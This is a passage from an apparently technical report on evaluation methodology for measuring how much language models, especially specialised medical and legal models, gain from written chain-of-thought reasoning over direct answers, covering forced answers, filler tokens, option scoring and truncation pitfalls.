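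A transformer that writes T steps before answering can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve, as long as the size of its internal vectors grows in proportion to the logarithm of the question's length. That is enough for the farmers' problem if the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of deals.

If the transformer's numerical precision can grow with the length of the question, the theorem's claim that it can't solve the farmers' problem directly rests on a conjecture that most specialists believe but nobody has proved. The positive half of the theorem guarantees only that suitable parameters exist, and training might not find them. But in the same paper's experiments, small transformers behaved much as the theory predicts. On three serial problems, including one like the farmers', models with written steps succeeded with only a few layers, while models without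 them needed many layers or failed altogether.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a bound of 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T sequential operations for the largest Gemma 3 model, where T is the length of the text in tokens. Doubling the length of a patient's file therefore raises the bound by only 20 operations. The bound would be far higher for a model that fed its internal vectors back into its first layer instead of written words, so an evaluator should find out whether a model does anything like this.

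A large gap on questions like the farmers' thus reflects the architecture. Further training in a field does not normally change the number of layers, so a specialised model has the same limit as its base model, and it would be unfair to count the gap as a failure of domain training.

On short problems, the gap between direct and chain-of-thought performance depends partly on what the model has practised. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, imagine a model that has learned only one-digit multiplication, multiplication by ten, and addition. It has never seen 7 × 26, but it can work out the answer by writing 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. A model that had practised two-digit multiplication might give 182 directly. Domain training can shrink this kind of gap, so comparisons between specialised and general models are more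 likely to be informative on problems of this size.

### How much models can do without writing

A particular model's practical limit on unwritten reasoning can't be derived from theory. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff et al.) measured this limit in human working time. The study tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, knowledge and other subjects, using prompts and restricted answer formats to prevent written reasoning. For each model, it estimated how long a person takes to answer questions that the model gets right half the time.

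For GPT-5.5, the figure was about three minutes. It has doubled roughly every 373 days, with a 95% interval from 167 to 691 days. Ward and colleagues also measured each question by the smallest number of reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve it. Without writing out its reasoning, GPT-5.5 could solve about half of the questions for which o3-mini needed around 1,500 tokens.

Candidates in professional exams often have only a minute or two for each multiple-choice question. A leading general model can therefore answer many of these questions without writing out its reasoning, even if it has no medical or legal specialisation.

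The three-minute figure is uncertain. For some benchmarks the researchers had no human times, so they used estimates from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In the main analysis, a single task also supplies all the items that take people more than half an hour. Claude Opus 4.7 did well on questions of under a minute and on that hour-long material, but poorly on five-minute questions, which suggests that the long task measures something else. The doubling time barely changes when any one benchmark is left out or when longer agentic tasks are added, so the upward trend looks more reliable than the exact level. With only the questions that people had been timed on, the estimated doubling time is 349 days, but the interval runs from 166 to 1,883. The researchers acknowledge that some of the benchmarks also test recall, so the figure doesn't measure reasoning alone.

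Multi-step recall questions show more clearly what a model can do in one pass. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. The model has to recall the age, then recall the element with that number. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-step questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of them and 18% of three-step questions. Every model was at or near chance on four-step questions. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt counted any reply that contained reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning went unseen.

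Whether steps depend on one another matters more than how many there are. Claude Opus 4.5 could recall two numbers and add them in 85.7% of cases, because it can look both up at the same time. When it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, it scored 7.3%. That last lookup can begin only when the sum is ready, after the input has passed through many of the model's layers. But when Greenblatt put all the facts in the prompt as tables and repeated the problem several times, the same model handled three steps perfectly and four steps more than 75% of the time. A model may therefore manage more unwritten steps on a legal question that includes the statute than on one that relies on memory.

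A model that knows each fact separately may still fail to combine them without writing out its reasoning. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews evidence that a model can find the intermediate answer in its early layers and then fail to use it in the later ones. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained models on facts about people until they answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly, but the models still failed to combine the facts in one pass. Training on examples of combined facts helped the models answer new questions about the people in those examples, but never about people whose facts had only appeared separately.

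In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers taught Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o invented facts. The models couldn't combine two invented facts without writing out their reasoning, but they could combine an invented fact with one they already knew. This matters for specialised models because fine-tuning often adds new facts one at a time. A legal model fine-tuned on a new tax code might know every section and still need to write out its reasoning to apply two of them together.

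Long texts can lower a model's accuracy. In the birth-year experiments of *Physics of Language Models*, even the largest models lost most of their advantage over guessing when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text, which is shorter than many patient histories.

The test in *Beyond Chains of Thought* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2025) rules out written reasoning. A typical item tells the model to reply, for example, in German if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5 and in English if it is smaller, and then sets an unrelated task. The language of the reply gives the answer, so the model has to decide before it writes anything. Across 4,000 items, 18 models scored between 11.5% and about 75%, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scoring highest. Low scores partly reflect models' tendency to reply in the language of the prompt, and Hagendorff and Fabi can't rule out that models used shortcuts. Still, an evaluator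 could turn many clinical or legal yes-or-no questions into this form.

### Filler tokens and trained-in steps

Some of the benefit of writing out reasoning comes from having more tokens to compute with, regardless of their content. Researchers test this by placing filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. Dots hardly helped when Wei and colleagues tried them in 2022, but several recent models do benefit from filler. Counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on Greenblatt's two-step questions from 46% to 60%, and on the three-step questions from 18% to 34%.

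*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) found similar gains in two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. It raised DeepSeek's accuracy on adding two recalled numbers by only three points. Filler placed before the question had no effect.

To see what the models were doing at the dots, they also translated the internal state at each one into the token it most resembled. When DeepSeek had to add the atomic numbers of two elements, the first number appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were usually there but the sum was missing. To check that the model was using this information, Brauer and colleagues copied the internal states at the dots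 from one problem into another. In a simpler task with one recalled number and 100 dots, the model then gave the answer to the problem the states came from 13% of the time.

Filler dots give a model more room to work in parallel, but they don't let it take more steps in sequence, because a dot, unlike a written intermediate result, is the same whatever the model has worked out. Consistent with this, Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate values at the dots appeared in the same order of layers as in an ordinary single pass, but spread over more positions. In written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down.

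Filler can also help models answer plain factual questions. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think" repeated to the same length, and accuracy on the 1,000 factual questions rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more repetition lowered accuracy. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), filler raised scores on general and scientific exam questions by up to 12.4 points, mostly in smaller models, but more than 64 filler tokens sharply lowered most models' scores.

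This suggests adding a run with filler to the hospital's comparison. If filler closes most of the gap between direct and chain-of-thought answers, the model needed more computation but not the written steps. If filler does nothing and written steps help a great deal, the improvement probably comes from the content of the steps. Both models should get the same filler, since it may affect a specialised model differently from its base model.

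Training can also teach a model to work without readable steps. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains models to replace written reasoning with a short series of abstract tokens that mean nothing to a reader. Timing seems to matter for methods like this. Brauer and colleagues recount that earlier researchers who included pause tokens from the start of pretraining saw gains on many benchmarks, while those who added them only during fine-tuning got mixed results. Most specialised models begin as finished general models, so their developers can usually add such tokens only during fine-tuning.

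A more direct method removes the written steps gradually. The developer trains the model on full worked solutions, then deletes the first remaining step from each solution and trains again, repeating this until only the question and answer remain. At each stage, the model has to do internally the step it has just stopped writing. If its accuracy holds up, it has internalised those steps in the plainest sense, and a small gap between its direct and chain-of-thought accuracy on that task would indicate internalised reasoning, as people usually assume. Ordinary domain training doesn't remove steps in this way, whether it uses textbooks, short answers or full reasoning traces. As with any direct answer, the method is also limited by how many dependent steps the model's layers can carry out, so a model that can manage ten can't absorb a thirty-step solution.

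## Building the direct-answer condition

After choosing the questions, the evaluator needs to get answers without any written reasoning. There are six common ways to do this, each with its own weakness.

| Method | What the evaluator does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Asks for the answer alone | Many models write out reasoning anyway |
| Strict request | Forbids any working | Some reasoning remains, mostly on open-ended questions |
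| Answer-only examples | Shows solved questions with just their answers | The examples also teach the answer format |
| Reasoning mode off | Changes a setting | The model can still reason in its ordinary reply |
| Forced answer | Begins the answer and stops the model after a few words | The unusual opening can itself lower accuracy |
| Option scoring | Compares the probabilities of the listed options | It needs listed options and access to probabilities |

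### Asking for the answer alone

Asking the model to answer directly is the easiest method and can be used with any model. Meincke and colleagues used a typical prompt: "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer." They compared it with "Think step by step" and with a default condition that added nothing to the question. Each model answered 198 PhD-level science questions 25 times per condition.

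In models without built-in reasoning, the step-by-step prompt outscored the direct one by 4.4 points (GPT-4o-mini, which could be chance) to 13.5 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash). Most default replies already contained some brief reasoning. For the study's three reasoning models, the difference was only −3.3 to 3.1 points, but these models reason before they reply whatever the prompt asks for, so their "direct" answers probably weren't direct.

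How often a request fails depends on the model. Ariel and colleagues measured this in 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. They repeated the experiment on six more models, four with at least 70 billion parameters, and on the commercial model Qwen4-Max. The main results come from three benchmarks: GSM8K, the 398 problems with numerical answers in MATH-500 (competition mathematics), and 25 logic and language tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The researchers held back a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, until they had analysed the other three.

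The researchers tested every model under three conditions: chain-of-thought, a requested direct answer and a forced direct answer. Small changes in a prompt's layout or wording can change accuracy, so they ran each condition with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates and averaged the results.

A requested answer counts as long if it exceeds 16 tokens, the limit for forced answers, and a model's share of long answers is its *w*. On average, models gave long answers to 43% of the questions in each of the two mathematics benchmarks and to 32% of those in BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, individual models ranged from 0% to 100%, and *w* did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave long answers to 41% of the GSM8K questions and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 27%, while the largest Mistral model, with 675 billion parameters, gave almost none.

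A long answer doesn't always contain reasoning. A language model judge classified 2,525 of the requested answers and marked 68% of the long ones on MATH-500, 63% on GSM8K and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard as containing a reasoning step. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question. Since at most 1% of short answers contained a reasoning step, *w* is an upper limit on how often a model reasons. It is also easy to measure, because it needs no answer key, and on mathematics a sample of 50 questions gave nearly the same values as the full run.

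The wording of the request also matters. Ariel and colleagues tried four versions of the sentence that asks for the final answer. On GSM8K, requested answers were more accurate than forced ones by an average of 6.8 points with one version and 17.8 with another. Rewriting one sentence could therefore change the gap between direct and chain-of-thought accuracy by 11 points. Forced answers varied much less, averaging between 22.8% and 25.1% correct under every request they tried.

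One of those requests was worded as strictly as possible: "Give only the final answer. Do not show any working under any circumstances." The models still gave long answers a third of the time.

*Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how strict requests work on yes/no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The six models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and three sizes of Qwen3. GPT-5.5 judged whether each reply contained an explicit inference, and agreed with five human annotators 98.8% of the time on average.

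With reasoning modes off or at their lowest setting and no further instruction, an inference appeared in 5% of replies to yes/no questions, 46% of replies to multiple-choice questions and nearly 100% of replies to open-ended ones. A strict request to answer without any reasoning lowered these figures to 0.1%, 5% and 62%. One open-ended problem was to find the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of 5√5. Despite the strict request, Qwen3-32B set up and solved an equation before answering 50. Under the same request, it gave only the answer when the problem came with four options or with 50 as a proposed answer to confirm.

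The strict request also lowered accuracy on open-ended questions by about 15 points, averaged over the five models that allow reasoning to be switched off completely. That loss is acceptable, because a direct-answer condition is supposed to remove whatever writing out the reasoning contributed. But most open-ended replies still contained reasoning, so the score averages replies with and without it, in a proportion the evaluator didn't choose.

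Strict requests are more dependable on professional exams because these are mostly multiple-choice, but compliance can still depend on the subject. With reasoning off, 95.5% of Qwen3-32B's replies to multiple-choice questions in the humanities, which include law, contained only the answer, compared with 36.4% in science and mathematics. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 36.8% and 34.3%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a request that works for one model or field will work for another.

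### Showing examples of bare answers

Another method is to put a few example questions in the prompt with only their answers, as Wei and colleagues did for their direct condition in 2022. This works well to stop models from writing out their reasoning. When Ariel and colleagues put five such examples before the request on GSM8K, *w* fell from 43.7% to 4.0%.

The examples lowered accuracy on requested direct answers by 5.7 points on average, presumably because many models stopped writing out reasoning that had been helping them. They raised accuracy on forced ones by 2.9 points, since forced answers never included written reasoning. A researcher who used only requested answers would conclude that the examples made the models worse at arithmetic.

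Examples also teach a model how to format its answer. On BIG-Bench Hard, examples raised requested accuracy by 21.7 points when the researchers accepted only answers in the required format, but by only 1.4 points when they also accepted correct answers in other formats. If an evaluator gives a general model examples only in the direct condition, its direct score may rise because it has learned the format, which would narrow the gap between direct and chain-of-thought scores for a reason unrelated to reasoning.

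### Switching the reasoning mode off

Switching off a model's reasoning mode is quick and applies to every question, but it removes only the long reasoning trace. The model can still write out its reasoning in the reply. In Lei and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the mode off included an explicit inference in 99.9% of its open-ended replies.

The setting may also fail to turn reasoning off. In Qwen3, adding a keyword to the prompt switched reasoning off. T-Systems, a company that hosts models, warns that the same keyword does nothing in Qwen 3.6, where reasoning has to be switched off through a separate parameter. An evaluator who reused an old script that relied on the keyword would get full reasoning in the direct condition. Some hosts also offer an "off" setting that hides the trace while the model keeps reasoning, so the token count is a better guide than the visible text to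 whether the model reasoned.

Evaluators can also skip the trace by writing an empty one for the model. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) began each reply with a reasoning block that held only the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The model then went straight to its solution. On a set of competition mathematics problems, with a budget of 700 tokens in both conditions, the model scored 51.3% this way and 28.9% with its normal trace.

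That result is useful for reducing token costs, but it doesn't show that the model can do without written reasoning, because the solution it wrote after the empty block was a step-by-step derivation. In this report's terms, Ma and colleagues compared a long chain-of-thought with a shorter one.

### Forcing the answer

An evaluator can keep written reasoning out of an ordinary reply by starting the final answer for the model and limiting how much it can add. Ariel and colleagues asked the models to put their final answers in a box. To force a direct answer, they began the reply with the opening of the box and let the model add at most 16 tokens, or 64 on HotpotQA, where some answers are long names. This requires an open-weight model or a service that lets the user write the start of the reply, as Alibaba's does for Qwen4-Max.

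In one MATH-500 problem, the task is to find the number Remmy should multiply 10 by to divide it by 2/3. When asked for only the answer, one of the Qwen models first wrote that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, then gave 3/2. When the start of its answer was supplied, the same model wrote 10 × 3/2, the whole calculation instead of the requested number.

The choice between requested and forced answers often changes which of two models appears to gain more from chain-of-thought. Ariel and colleagues compared every pair of models and found that the order reversed for 18% of pairs on BIG-Bench Hard, 20% on GSM8K and 21% on MATH-500. Many of these reversals involved clear differences in gain. On MATH-500, 314 pairs had gains at least 5 points apart under both kinds of direct answer, and 50 of those pairs reversed. Switching to a different prompt template reversed only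 4% to 8% of pairs.

Claiming that a specialised model gains less from chain-of-thought than a general one means comparing one such pair. If the models were asked, rather than forced, to answer directly, there is roughly a one-in-five chance that forcing them would have given the opposite result. This estimate assumes that specialised and general models differ in this respect about as much as the models in the study.

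The choice between requested and forced answers can also change broader conclusions. On MATH-500, the gain rose with model size in seven of eight model series with requested answers, and in four with forced ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, it rose with size in six series with requested answers and in all eight with forced ones.

The right kind of direct answer to test depends on how the model will be used. A hospital that will ask its model for bare answers should test it with the same request, because any reasoning the model writes unasked will also help in use. Ariel and colleagues considered a team that could run chain-of-thought on only a third of its models and would ask the rest for direct answers. They calculated that if the team chose that third by their gains over forced answers instead of requested ones, each chosen model would gain about 9 points less on GSM8K and 13 points less on MATH-500.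 A team that doesn't yet know how it will run its models can divide its trial questions between forced and requested answers.

Only forced answers are relevant to what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Requested answers can still be informative if the evaluator also knows how often the model wrote more than the answer.

### Correcting for long answers

A model's accuracy on requested answers, R, is an average over its long answers and its short ones:

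R = *w* × (accuracy of long answers) + (1 − *w*) × (accuracy of short answers)

Suppose that long answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought, C, because they contain reasoning, and that short ones are as accurate as forced answers, F. Then R = *w*C + (1 − *w*)F. Subtracting this from C gives

C − R = (1 − *w*)(C − F)

Ariel and colleagues call the right-hand side the corrected gain. It estimates the gap that an evaluator would find with requested answers from the gap found with forced ones. Here are two invented models, with accuracies in per cent:

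| Model | F | C | *w* | R | Gap with requested answers (C − R) | Gap with forced answers (C − F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers briefly | 50 | 80 | 0 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Usually writes anyway | 50 | 80 | 0.8 | 74 | 6 | 30 |

Both models answer half the questions correctly when they are prevented from writing out their reasoning, so their ability without written reasoning is the same. But when they are only asked to answer directly, the gap between direct and chain-of-thought accuracy is 30 points for one model and 6 for the other.

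Domain training can easily produce such a difference. A legal model fine-tuned on written solutions will probably write solutions often, so its *w* will be high and its requested gap small, whether or not it has internalised anything. A legal model fine-tuned on one-word answers would have a low *w*, and its requested gap could be larger than that of a general model that often writes solutions, even if the legal model could answer more questions correctly without written reasoning.

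The formula's two assumptions hold only roughly. On MATH-500, long requested answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% for chain-of-thought and 17.7% for forced answers to the same questions. Short requested answers were right 24.3% of the time, compared with 27.9% for forced answers. Models also wrote long answers more often on harder questions, so the long and short answers came from somewhat different problems.

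Even so, the correction works fairly well in mathematics. Qwen4-Max has a *w* of 79% and a gain of 16.0 points over forced answers, so the formula predicts a requested gain of 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. Ariel and colleagues ranked the 29 models on MATH-500 by forced gain and by requested gain, and the two rankings disagreed on the order of 84 of the 406 pairs. Using corrected gains instead of forced gains reduced the number of disagreements to 24. On GSM8K, it fell from 83 to 48.

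A reader who knows only a published requested gap and the model's *w* could try reversing the formula by dividing the gap by 1 − *w*. For Qwen4-Max this gives 2.7 ÷ 0.21 = 12.9 points, which is much closer to 16.0 than the published-style figure of 2.7. But the division also magnifies errors. At a *w* of 80%, a one-point error in the requested gap becomes a five-point error in the result.

On HotpotQA, the order of the models reversed for 21% of pairs, and correcting for *w* did not help. Many correct answers are long names, so a reply could exceed 16 tokens without containing any reasoning, and the judge found a reasoning step in only 20% of the long replies. Chain-of-thought also added little, with a median gain of 0.7 points over forced answers, so small differences were enough to reorder the models. A legal test whose answers are case names or statutory references would probably have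 the same problem, so an evaluator would have to read a sample of the replies instead of counting tokens.

### When forcing lowers the score

A forced answer excludes written reasoning more reliably than a request does, but a low forced score doesn't always mean that the model needed to write. Lei and colleagues also began replies for four of their models, the three sizes of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These are the average accuracies, in per cent:

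| Questions | Reasoning mode off | Strict request | Answer begun for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 83.9 | 83.9 | 74.7 |
| Multiple-choice | 77.7 | 72.7 | 59.9 |
| Open-ended | 83.8 | 71.6 | 32.8 |

Accuracy on the open-ended questions, which were all mathematics, fell 51 points from the first column to the last. This is unsurprising, because nearly every reply in the first column contained reasoning. The yes/no questions are more informative, because almost no replies to them contained an inference under the strict request, yet beginning the answer lowered accuracy by another 9 points. Since there was hardly any written reasoning left to remove, most of that loss presumably came from the method itself.

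One likely cause is that a reply that opens with a half-finished answer is unlike most of what the model saw in training. Some models left the box empty or never closed it. Others filled it and then gave a revised answer later, which didn't count because Lei and colleagues scored only the first box. Occasionally a model wrote its reasoning inside the box, so an evaluator who begins the answer also needs a tight token limit to prevent this.

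Strict answer formats can also lower direct-answer scores. On BIG-Bench Hard, an 8.9-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 17.8% on forced answers when Ariel and colleagues accepted only the required format, and 48.5% when they also accepted correct answers in other formats. Anyone using the lower figure would have mistaken about 30 points of formatting errors for a lack of unwritten reasoning.

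On MATH-500, Ariel and colleagues found that forced answers were slightly more accurate than short requested answers to the same questions, with no general loss like the one on Lei and colleagues' yes/no questions. The prompts may explain the difference. Ariel and colleagues told the model to give only its final answer and then began that answer, so the opening matched the instruction. Lei and colleagues began the answer without forbidding reasoning. It therefore seems sensible to keep the request for only a final answer when forcing one.

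Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was still the one clear exception among the 29 models. It gave long answers to only 4% of the MATH-500 problems, so its requested and forced scores should have been close. But it scored 36.2% when asked for the answer and 50.7% when the researchers began the answer for it, so forcing can evidently raise a score as well as lower it.

An evaluator can check for such effects by taking the questions that a model answered briefly when asked to, and comparing those answers with its forced answers to the same questions. Neither set contains much reasoning, so a large difference between them suggests that forcing the answer had a side effect. When comparing a specialised model with its base model, the evaluator has to check both, since fine-tuning may have made one of them more sensitive to an unfamiliar opening.

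### Scoring the options

With option scoring, the evaluator gives the model the question and the lettered options, runs it once, and reads off the probability of each letter as the next token, so the model doesn't write anything. Suppose A has a probability of 0.30, B 0.15, C 0.10 and D 0.05. The remaining 0.40 belongs to other tokens, such as the first word of an explanation. The evaluator ignores those tokens and divides each letter's probability by the letters' total, 0.60, which gives A 50%, B 25%, C 17% and D 8%, so the model's answer is A.

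This method prevents written reasoning, and every result is a valid option, so there are no formatting errors. It also shows how strongly the model favoured its answer. But it works only for questions that come with options, and these can help a model by giving it candidates to check. When Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones for Qwen3-32B with reasoning off, its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 52.6%.

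Option scoring and written answers can also give different results for the same model. MedGemma, Google's medical model, scored higher with option scoring than with any of the prompts that Sadanandan and Behzadan tried. Option scoring may put small models at a disadvantage because they are less adapted to answering this way. In *Large Decision Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 models of several sizes to answer by option probabilities. Accuracy rose by 15.8 points at the small end of the range, which starts at 0.8 billion parameters, and by 2.3 points at 27 billion. A sixteenth of the training data produced most of the gain, and the researchers conclude that the training changed how the models' existing knowledge was read out, without adding knowledge of the tasks.

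The researchers also measured the gap in a 27-billion-parameter model without this training. On three sets of questions, it scored 89.1%, 87.5% and 79.3% by option scoring. When it reasoned in writing four times and they took the majority answer, it scored 96.9%, 96.8% and 85.1%. The gap was between 5.8 and 9.3 points, though some of it may come from the voting. In a separate analysis of three models with one attempt each, written reasoning helped most on exact calculations with dates and numbers, where option scoring reached 56–66% and written reasoning reached 98–100%.

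Several companies now sell models built for this kind of answer. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, describes these "decision models" as choosing from a fixed set of options in one call and returning a probability for each. It also checks whether a model's choice stays the same when the options are reordered or reworded. Anyone using option scoring can apply this check by shuffling the options and rerunning the questions, since picking B regardless of which answer is listed there isn't evidence of medical knowledge.

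*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 decision models with 15 configurations of ordinary language models on 1,273 US medical exam questions from MedQA. The decision models scored between 67.7% and 89.1%, and the ordinary models between 78.3% and 96.9%. The best decision model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, cost less than four cents per thousand questions.

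Measuring the gain from chain-of-thought requires testing one model under two conditions, and a decision model supplies only the direct one. The two best scores differ by nearly 8 points, but they belong to different models, so the difference does not measure the value of written reasoning in medicine. GPT-6 Luna was tested both as a decision model and as an ordinary one, but Freyer and colleagues could not establish whether the two versions share the same parameters.

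The score of 89.1% also shows that a model can answer most of this exam's questions correctly without writing out any reasoning, so a small gap on MedQA is weak evidence that a particular medical model has special abilities. However, the questions have been public for years, and the researchers did not measure how many the models had seen in training.

The probabilities that models give their answers need checking too. TypeSafe's JEV gave 877 of its answers a probability of at least 90%, and 98.3% of those were right, compared with 87.2% of such answers from another model, Solar Decide Flash.

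*Osler* (2026) introduces two specialised decision models for medicine, with about 4.6 and 8.4 billion parameters, and reports that general decision models do well on medical exams but struggle with real clinical notes. Simple fine-tuning on notes and patient records improved results on them but lowered accuracy on other clinical questions by 2 to 4 points. So even a clean direct-answer score on exam questions may not predict how well a model handles a hospital's own records.

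### Models that always reason

Most of these methods are unavailable for some of the strongest models. OpenAI's developers' guide for GPT-5.6 lists "none" as a reasoning setting for the whole family, including the flagship. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept that setting, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, and neither do GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to OpenAI's documentation. Option scoring isn't possible on these models either, because OpenAI provides token probabilities only when reasoning is off.

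A short output limit doesn't prevent hidden reasoning and can produce a badly misleading result. OpenAI hides the reasoning tokens but counts them towards the limit, so a model restricted to 16 tokens could use them all on hidden reasoning and return an empty reply. If the evaluator marked such replies as wrong, the direct score would fall sharply and the model would appear to depend completely on written reasoning.

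An evaluator could instead test a related model, such as GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, all of which still accept "none". The evaluator would have to check the model's visible replies for reasoning, as with any other model, and the result would apply only to the model tested.

Another way to get direct answers is to choose the lowest reasoning setting, ask for the answer alone, and check the number of reasoning tokens that OpenAI reports with each reply. The evaluator can treat replies with zero reasoning tokens and no visible working as direct answers. These will probably come mostly from easy questions, since OpenAI's models reason less on simple tasks. The evaluator should therefore compare them only with chain-of-thought answers to the same questions, and state what share of the test they cover.

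If almost every reply involves hidden reasoning, the evaluator can still compare low and high reasoning settings, but this measures only the value of additional reasoning. Freyer and colleagues ran three general models on MedQA at both settings. The higher setting changed accuracy by 1.0 point for GPT-6 Luna, −0.9 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 1.3 for Qwen3.8-27B. None of these changes was clearly distinguishable from chance. Someone who treated the low-setting replies as direct answers would conclude that all three models had internalised medical reasoning, but that setting only limited how much they reasoned before answering.

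## Building the chain-of-thought condition

The gap is the chain-of-thought score minus the direct score, so a low chain-of-thought score can shrink it just as a high direct score can. Suppose the hospital's medical model would score 80% directly and 86% with chain-of-thought if it finished every reply, but the output limit cuts off one in ten chain-of-thought replies before the answer. If the evaluator marks those replies wrong, the chain-of-thought score falls to about 77% and the gap changes from 6 points to −3, so the output limit makes the model appear to do better without written reasoning.

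The wording of the instruction, the examples in the prompt, the output limit, the rule for finding the answer in the reply and the number of attempts all affect whether a chain-of-thought score reflects the best written reasoning a model can produce. It also matters whether the reasoning comes from an instruction or a built-in mode.

### A medical model that did worse with reasoning

The medical model MedGemma is a good example of why these choices matter, because Sadanandan and Behzadan found that it did worse with chain-of-thought. They gave the 4-billion-parameter version 4,183 four-option questions from MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams in 21 subjects. Accuracy fell 5.7 points, from 47.6% when the prompt asked for just the letter to 41.9% when it asked for step-by-step reasoning.

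With chain-of-thought, 750 right answers became wrong and 512 wrong answers became right, a net loss of 238 questions that is too large to be due to chance. The published breakdown contains a mistake, because it lists another 1,511 questions as right in both conditions, and 1,511 + 750 would make the direct score 54.1% instead of 47.6%. Either way, the chain-of-thought score is 5.7 points lower than the direct score.

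Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that MedGemma had internalised clinical reasoning in training, and that the instruction to reason step by step may have overridden it with something less reliable. On a question about which drug treats acute gout, MedGemma correctly chose colchicine when it answered directly. With chain-of-thought, it wrote that colchicine is effective for acute flares, discussed side effects, and then chose allopurinol, which doctors use to prevent attacks.

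### The output limit and the rule for finding the answer

Sadanandan and Behzadan limited every reply to 256 tokens, or about 190 English words. They considered this enough for chain-of-thought, but one of the replies they print suggests otherwise. The question describes a six-month-old with curd-like white patches inside the cheek. Asked directly, MedGemma correctly answered D, candidiasis (thrush). With chain-of-thought, it began with "A) Tuberculosis", described this as rare in children, and moved on to B, lichen planus. According to the note that follows, the limit cut the reply off and the model selected A.

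MedGemma does not choose tuberculosis in the printed text. The researchers extracted answers by automatically searching for the first valid option letter, which in this reply is the label of the first option it discusses. If a model works through the options in order and runs out of tokens, this rule can record its answer as A regardless of what it would have concluded. The study prints two other wrong replies with their options, one on gout and one on the longest cranial nerve. Both start with the first option and count as A. Over the whole test, the share of answers recorded as A rose from 45.9% with direct answers to 52.3% with chain-of-thought, although A was correct for only 32.2% of the questions.

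Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that answer extraction can't explain the gap, because it failed on only 2.1% of chain-of-thought replies and 1.4% of direct ones. But those figures cover only replies in which the search found no usable answer. A truncated reply that starts with "A)" contains a letter, so it would count as a successful extraction.

The researchers don't report how many replies hit the limit. In a sample of 200 questions answered incorrectly with chain-of-thought but correctly without it, 90.7% of the replies ran past 500 characters. The researchers take this as a sign that longer reasoning gives errors more chances to build up. Since 256 tokens of English is roughly 1,000 characters, many of these replies could also have been cut short.

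Part of MedGemma's loss may be real rather than an effect of truncation. In *Think Less, Code Better*, Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of truncation on small programming models with a limit of 512 tokens. Telling one of them, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 billion parameters, to think step by step lengthened its average reply from 227 to 339 tokens and raised the share of truncated replies from 1.2% to 9.1%. Every truncated reply failed, but the researchers estimated that truncation explained only about a third of the model's 15.2-point loss. The rest came from complete replies with worse code.

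An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by setting the limit well above the length of the longest replies, asking the model to end with a fixed phrase such as "Final answer: C", and reading the answer only from that phrase. Reporting truncated replies separately from wrong ones also helps readers see how much of the gap truncation could explain.

### Wording, examples and repeated attempts

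Two instructions that both ask for reasoning can give very different scores. Ghoshal and colleagues tried 12 one-line openings on 82 Python problems with the small tuned Qwen model. It solved 28 problems after "Think step by step before implementing", 40 after "Plan your solution before coding", and 39 with no instruction. Compared with no instruction, the gap is −13.5 points for the first request and +1.2 for the second. The best opening, with 46 problems solved, only mentioned an expert programmer and didn't ask for reasoning. The ranking is rough with so few problems, but a difference of 12 problems between two similar instructions is large.

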